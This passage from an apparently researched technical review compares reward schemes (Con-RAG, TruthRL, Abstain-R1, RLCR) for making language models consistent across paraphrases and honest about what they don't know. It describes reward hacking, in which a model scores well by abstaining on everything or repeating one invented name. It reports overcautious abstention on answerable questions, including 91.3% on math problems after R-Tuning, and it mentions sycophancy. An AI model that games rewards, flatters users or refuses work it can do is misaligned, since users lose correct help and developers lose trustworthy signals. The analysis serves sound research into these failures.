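The first term penalises inaccurate ratings and the second penalises ratings that vary with the wording. With the most extensive rewording, the 4-billion-parameter model rated the same behaviour as a failure under one wording and a success under another in 20.0% of cases before training and 5.7% afterwards. Its average rating error also fell, from 1.02 to 0.37, so it hadn't simply learned to give everything the same rating.

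But Jeung and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so ordinary training on robot data might explain much of the gain. RoboReward-4B, a model of the same size trained to rate robots, gave contradictory answers in 8.6% of cases on the same test. Li and colleagues compared augmentation with and without a consistency term, which penalised differences between the action probabilities under two wordings. The term made no measurable difference, but augmentation had already removed nearly all of the loss, leaving little to improve.

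*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers trained models to respond as they would have without an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about the user's opinion. They compared matching a model's outputs across prompts with matching its internal activations. Because the training data comes from the model itself, developers don't have to write new target responses. But if the model invents Thomas Gearie when asked a factual question plainly, training it to match that answer would spread the invention to every other wording.

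### Rewarding agreement within a group

Con-RAG, a method from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. It applies to systems that search for documents before answering. For each training question:

1. Another model writes six paraphrases.
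2. The system finds documents for each paraphrase, and the model being trained writes four replies to each.
3. Each reply earns a reward for resembling the replies to the other paraphrases.
4. Training makes a reply more likely if it earned more than the average for its paraphrase.

With $o_{ij}$ for reply *j* to paraphrase *i*, *n* paraphrases and *g* replies to each, the reward is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

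The similarity score mostly counts shared words. To save computation, the researchers compared each reply with only three others. For questions with short answers, they added an equally weighted reward for accuracy.

The table compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows how often answers to different paraphrases agreed, followed by accuracy on the original questions.

| Dataset | No further training | Trained on paraphrases with answers | Con-RAG |
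|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8%, 56.0% | 58.2%, 24.0% | 91.3%, 77.0% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5%, 37.0% | 70.5%, 39.7% | 73.6%, 45.0% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2%, 8.0% | 69.3%, 22.0% | 72.3%, 23.0% |
| 2Wiki | 65.5%, 28.0% | 66.2%, 33.0% | 77.8%, 39.0% |

Augmentation alone produced most of the improvement in agreement on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but little on 2Wiki, and it badly hurt results on TriviaQA. A smaller experiment isolates the group reward better. When Qwen-2.5 3B was trained on TriviaQA with only the accuracy reward, its answers agreed 75.0% of the time. Adding the group reward raised agreement to 81.8% and accuracy from 54.0% to 60.0%. So agreement across paraphrases can be a useful training signal in its own right, at least for short answers.

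The same model wrote the paraphrases for training and testing, so the gains might be smaller on questions that people reword themselves. The main results also count both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, and the reward doesn't distinguish them either. A model that says "I don't know" to every wording gets the full reward for agreement and none for accuracy, as does a model that makes up the answer "Thomas Gearie" every time.

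For questions with long answers, the researchers rewarded only agreement. To prevent reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, they also penalised the model for drifting far from its original version. On ELI5, a set of requests for explanations, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and a judge model's accuracy rating rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, agreement rose by 6 points and the accuracy rating fell by 2. The model therefore didn't settle on one empty reply, which the agreement reward alone would not have discouraged.

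### When abstaining on everything pays

Adding a reward for honesty doesn't remove this danger if the penalty for disagreement is too heavy. Suppose a model gets the right answer under 7 of 10 wordings and a wrong one under the other 3. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The developer also subtracts *λ* times the share of wordings whose outcome differs from the most common one. If the model always answers, it earns an average of

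$$0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3\lambda = 0.4 - 0.3\lambda$$

A model that abstains under every wording earns 0, which beats always answering when *λ* is above 4/3. If it abstains only on the three wordings it gets wrong, it earns 0.7 − 0.3*λ*, because those three outcomes still differ from the rest.

| Policy | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 2 | *λ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
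| Abstains on the three it gets wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Abstains on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on all ten | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Being right under every wording is always best, but the model has to learn to retrieve the fact under three more wordings to get there. Learning to say "I don't know" may be much easier. The danger is also greatest where the model's recall is weakest. If *a* is the share of wordings it gets right, universal abstention beats always answering once

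$$\lambda > \frac{2a-1}{1-a}$$

That limit is 8 for a model that is right under 90% of wordings and 0.5 for one that is right under 60%.

Training can make a model abstain on almost every question even without a consistency penalty. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called R-Tuning, which replaces the training answers to questions a model can't answer with "I don't know". After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. Option capture showed a similar failure in smaller models.

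A measure of consistency can be designed so that constant replies earn no credit. In an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Oesterheld had models rate critiques of arguments, along with 398 lightly reworded versions. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for a model's average ratings of two equivalent critiques, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ for the variances of the ratings and *n* for the number of ratings of each, he estimated the inconsistency of a pair as

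$$\frac{(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 - (s_x^2+s_y^2)/n}{\text{variance of the model's ratings across all critiques}}$$

The subtraction removes the expected effect of noise. The division stops a model from looking consistent just because it gives everything nearly the same rating. For abstention, a developer could likewise divide the variation within paraphrase sets by the variation between sets. A model that always abstains would have no variation of either kind, so it would get no score. Oesterheld notes that a model could still improve its score by giving more extreme ratings.

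One researcher wanted to know whether consistency could serve as a reward where right answers are hard to check, as in philosophy. He found only weak evidence that it could. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.38, or 0.19 with one outlier included. Across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, it was 0.24, so inconsistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in error. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was close to zero. He didn't train any model on the measure, so the effect of such training remains untested. But these results give little reason to expect that rewarding consistency alone would make a model more accurate, let alone more honest.

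### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL, the method Wei and colleagues propose, uses the same basic reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, with no penalty for disagreement. It compares several replies to the same question. If the model abstains in one reply and invents a name in another, a reward for correctness alone gives both the same failing score, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. TruthRL scores the abstention higher, which makes it more likely next time. If one of the replies is right, its probability increases most.

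The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, without access to documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Example answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half with almost no loss of right ones. R-Tuning abstained about as often but gave far fewer right answers, so TruthRL's abstentions fell more often on questions the model would have got wrong. Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, as expected when a guess can earn a reward and an abstention cannot.

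Developers can adjust how cautious the model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. Like a penalty for wrong answers, this reward sets how confident the model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set that threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. In a version of the test with documents, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions at these settings, rising with the threshold as expected.

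Wei and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on others, and the behaviour carried over to new questions. Their main tests don't reword the same question, and the reward gives no reason to expect consistency if recall depends on the wording. A model with a 70% chance of being right under one wording and 30% under another gets the highest expected reward by answering the first and abstaining on the second. That satisfies the per-wording standard of honesty but not the all-wordings standard.

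Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, concentrate on questions that have no answer, such as a mathematics problem that never defines one of its variables. On these, their model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. On questions with an answer, it earns 1 for getting it right, 0 for getting it wrong and −1 for "I don't know". They also tried weaker versions of that last penalty when training Qwen2.5 3B:

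| Penalty for abstaining on an answerable question | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on twice as many answerable questions as before training. The full penalty prevented most of that increase while keeping much of the gain on unanswerable questions. The model also abstained on more unanswerable questions in two datasets it hadn't trained on, rising from 30.0% to 40.1% in one and from 82.3% to 91.4% in the other.

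But the same penalty works against honesty when a question has an answer that the model has never seen, as with the question about the first keeper at Orran Point. An honest "I don't know" would score −1, and an invented name would score 0. The training therefore encourages a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Liang and colleagues say that refusals learned from examples alone can vary under paraphrasing, but their main tests use new datasets, not held-out wordings.

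### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence *q* with every answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty from the ordinary reward for correctness. With *o* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model earns most on average by stating *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then

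$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence in them.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

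| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR made confidence far more accurate on the dataset used for training. On other datasets, it roughly halved the average error to 21 points, which is still large, and the model often assigned a total confidence of more than 100% to answers that couldn't all be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

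Damani and colleagues had the model assess the same answer several times, and in most cases its stated confidence varied little. This measures noise rather than the effect of wording, because the question never changed. RLCR also rewards calibration separately for each prompt, so if the model's accuracy depends on the wording, its stated confidence should too.

### Combining consistency and honesty

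The table compares the reward each method would give on the lighthouse question if the model gave the same reply to every wording. The RLCR rewards are for a model that states 90% confidence in any name and 0% in "I don't know".

| Reply to every wording | Correctness only | Con-RAG | TruthRL | Abstain-R1 | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
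| The same invented name | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.81 |

Only TruthRL and RLCR reward "I don't know" more than an invented name, and neither rewards consistency across paraphrases. Con-RAG does, but its reward is the same whether the model says "I don't know" to every paraphrase or gives the same invented answer each time.

A developer could combine the two aims by deciding once for each set of paraphrases whether the model knows the answer. If the model gives the right name for several wordings, it has probably stored that name and should give it for every wording in the set. If it never gives the right name, it should answer "I don't know" to every wording. The developer could then use matched pairs to check that the model hadn't become consistent by always abstaining.

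The hard cases are facts that the model recalls under only one or two wordings. Training it to answer under the other wordings too could teach it to give names it doesn't know. In the TruthRL experiments, training on example answers alone similarly led to more wrong answers. Leaving those facts out of training, or accepting "I don't know" for them, would be safer, but it would give up some knowledge that better training might have made reliable.
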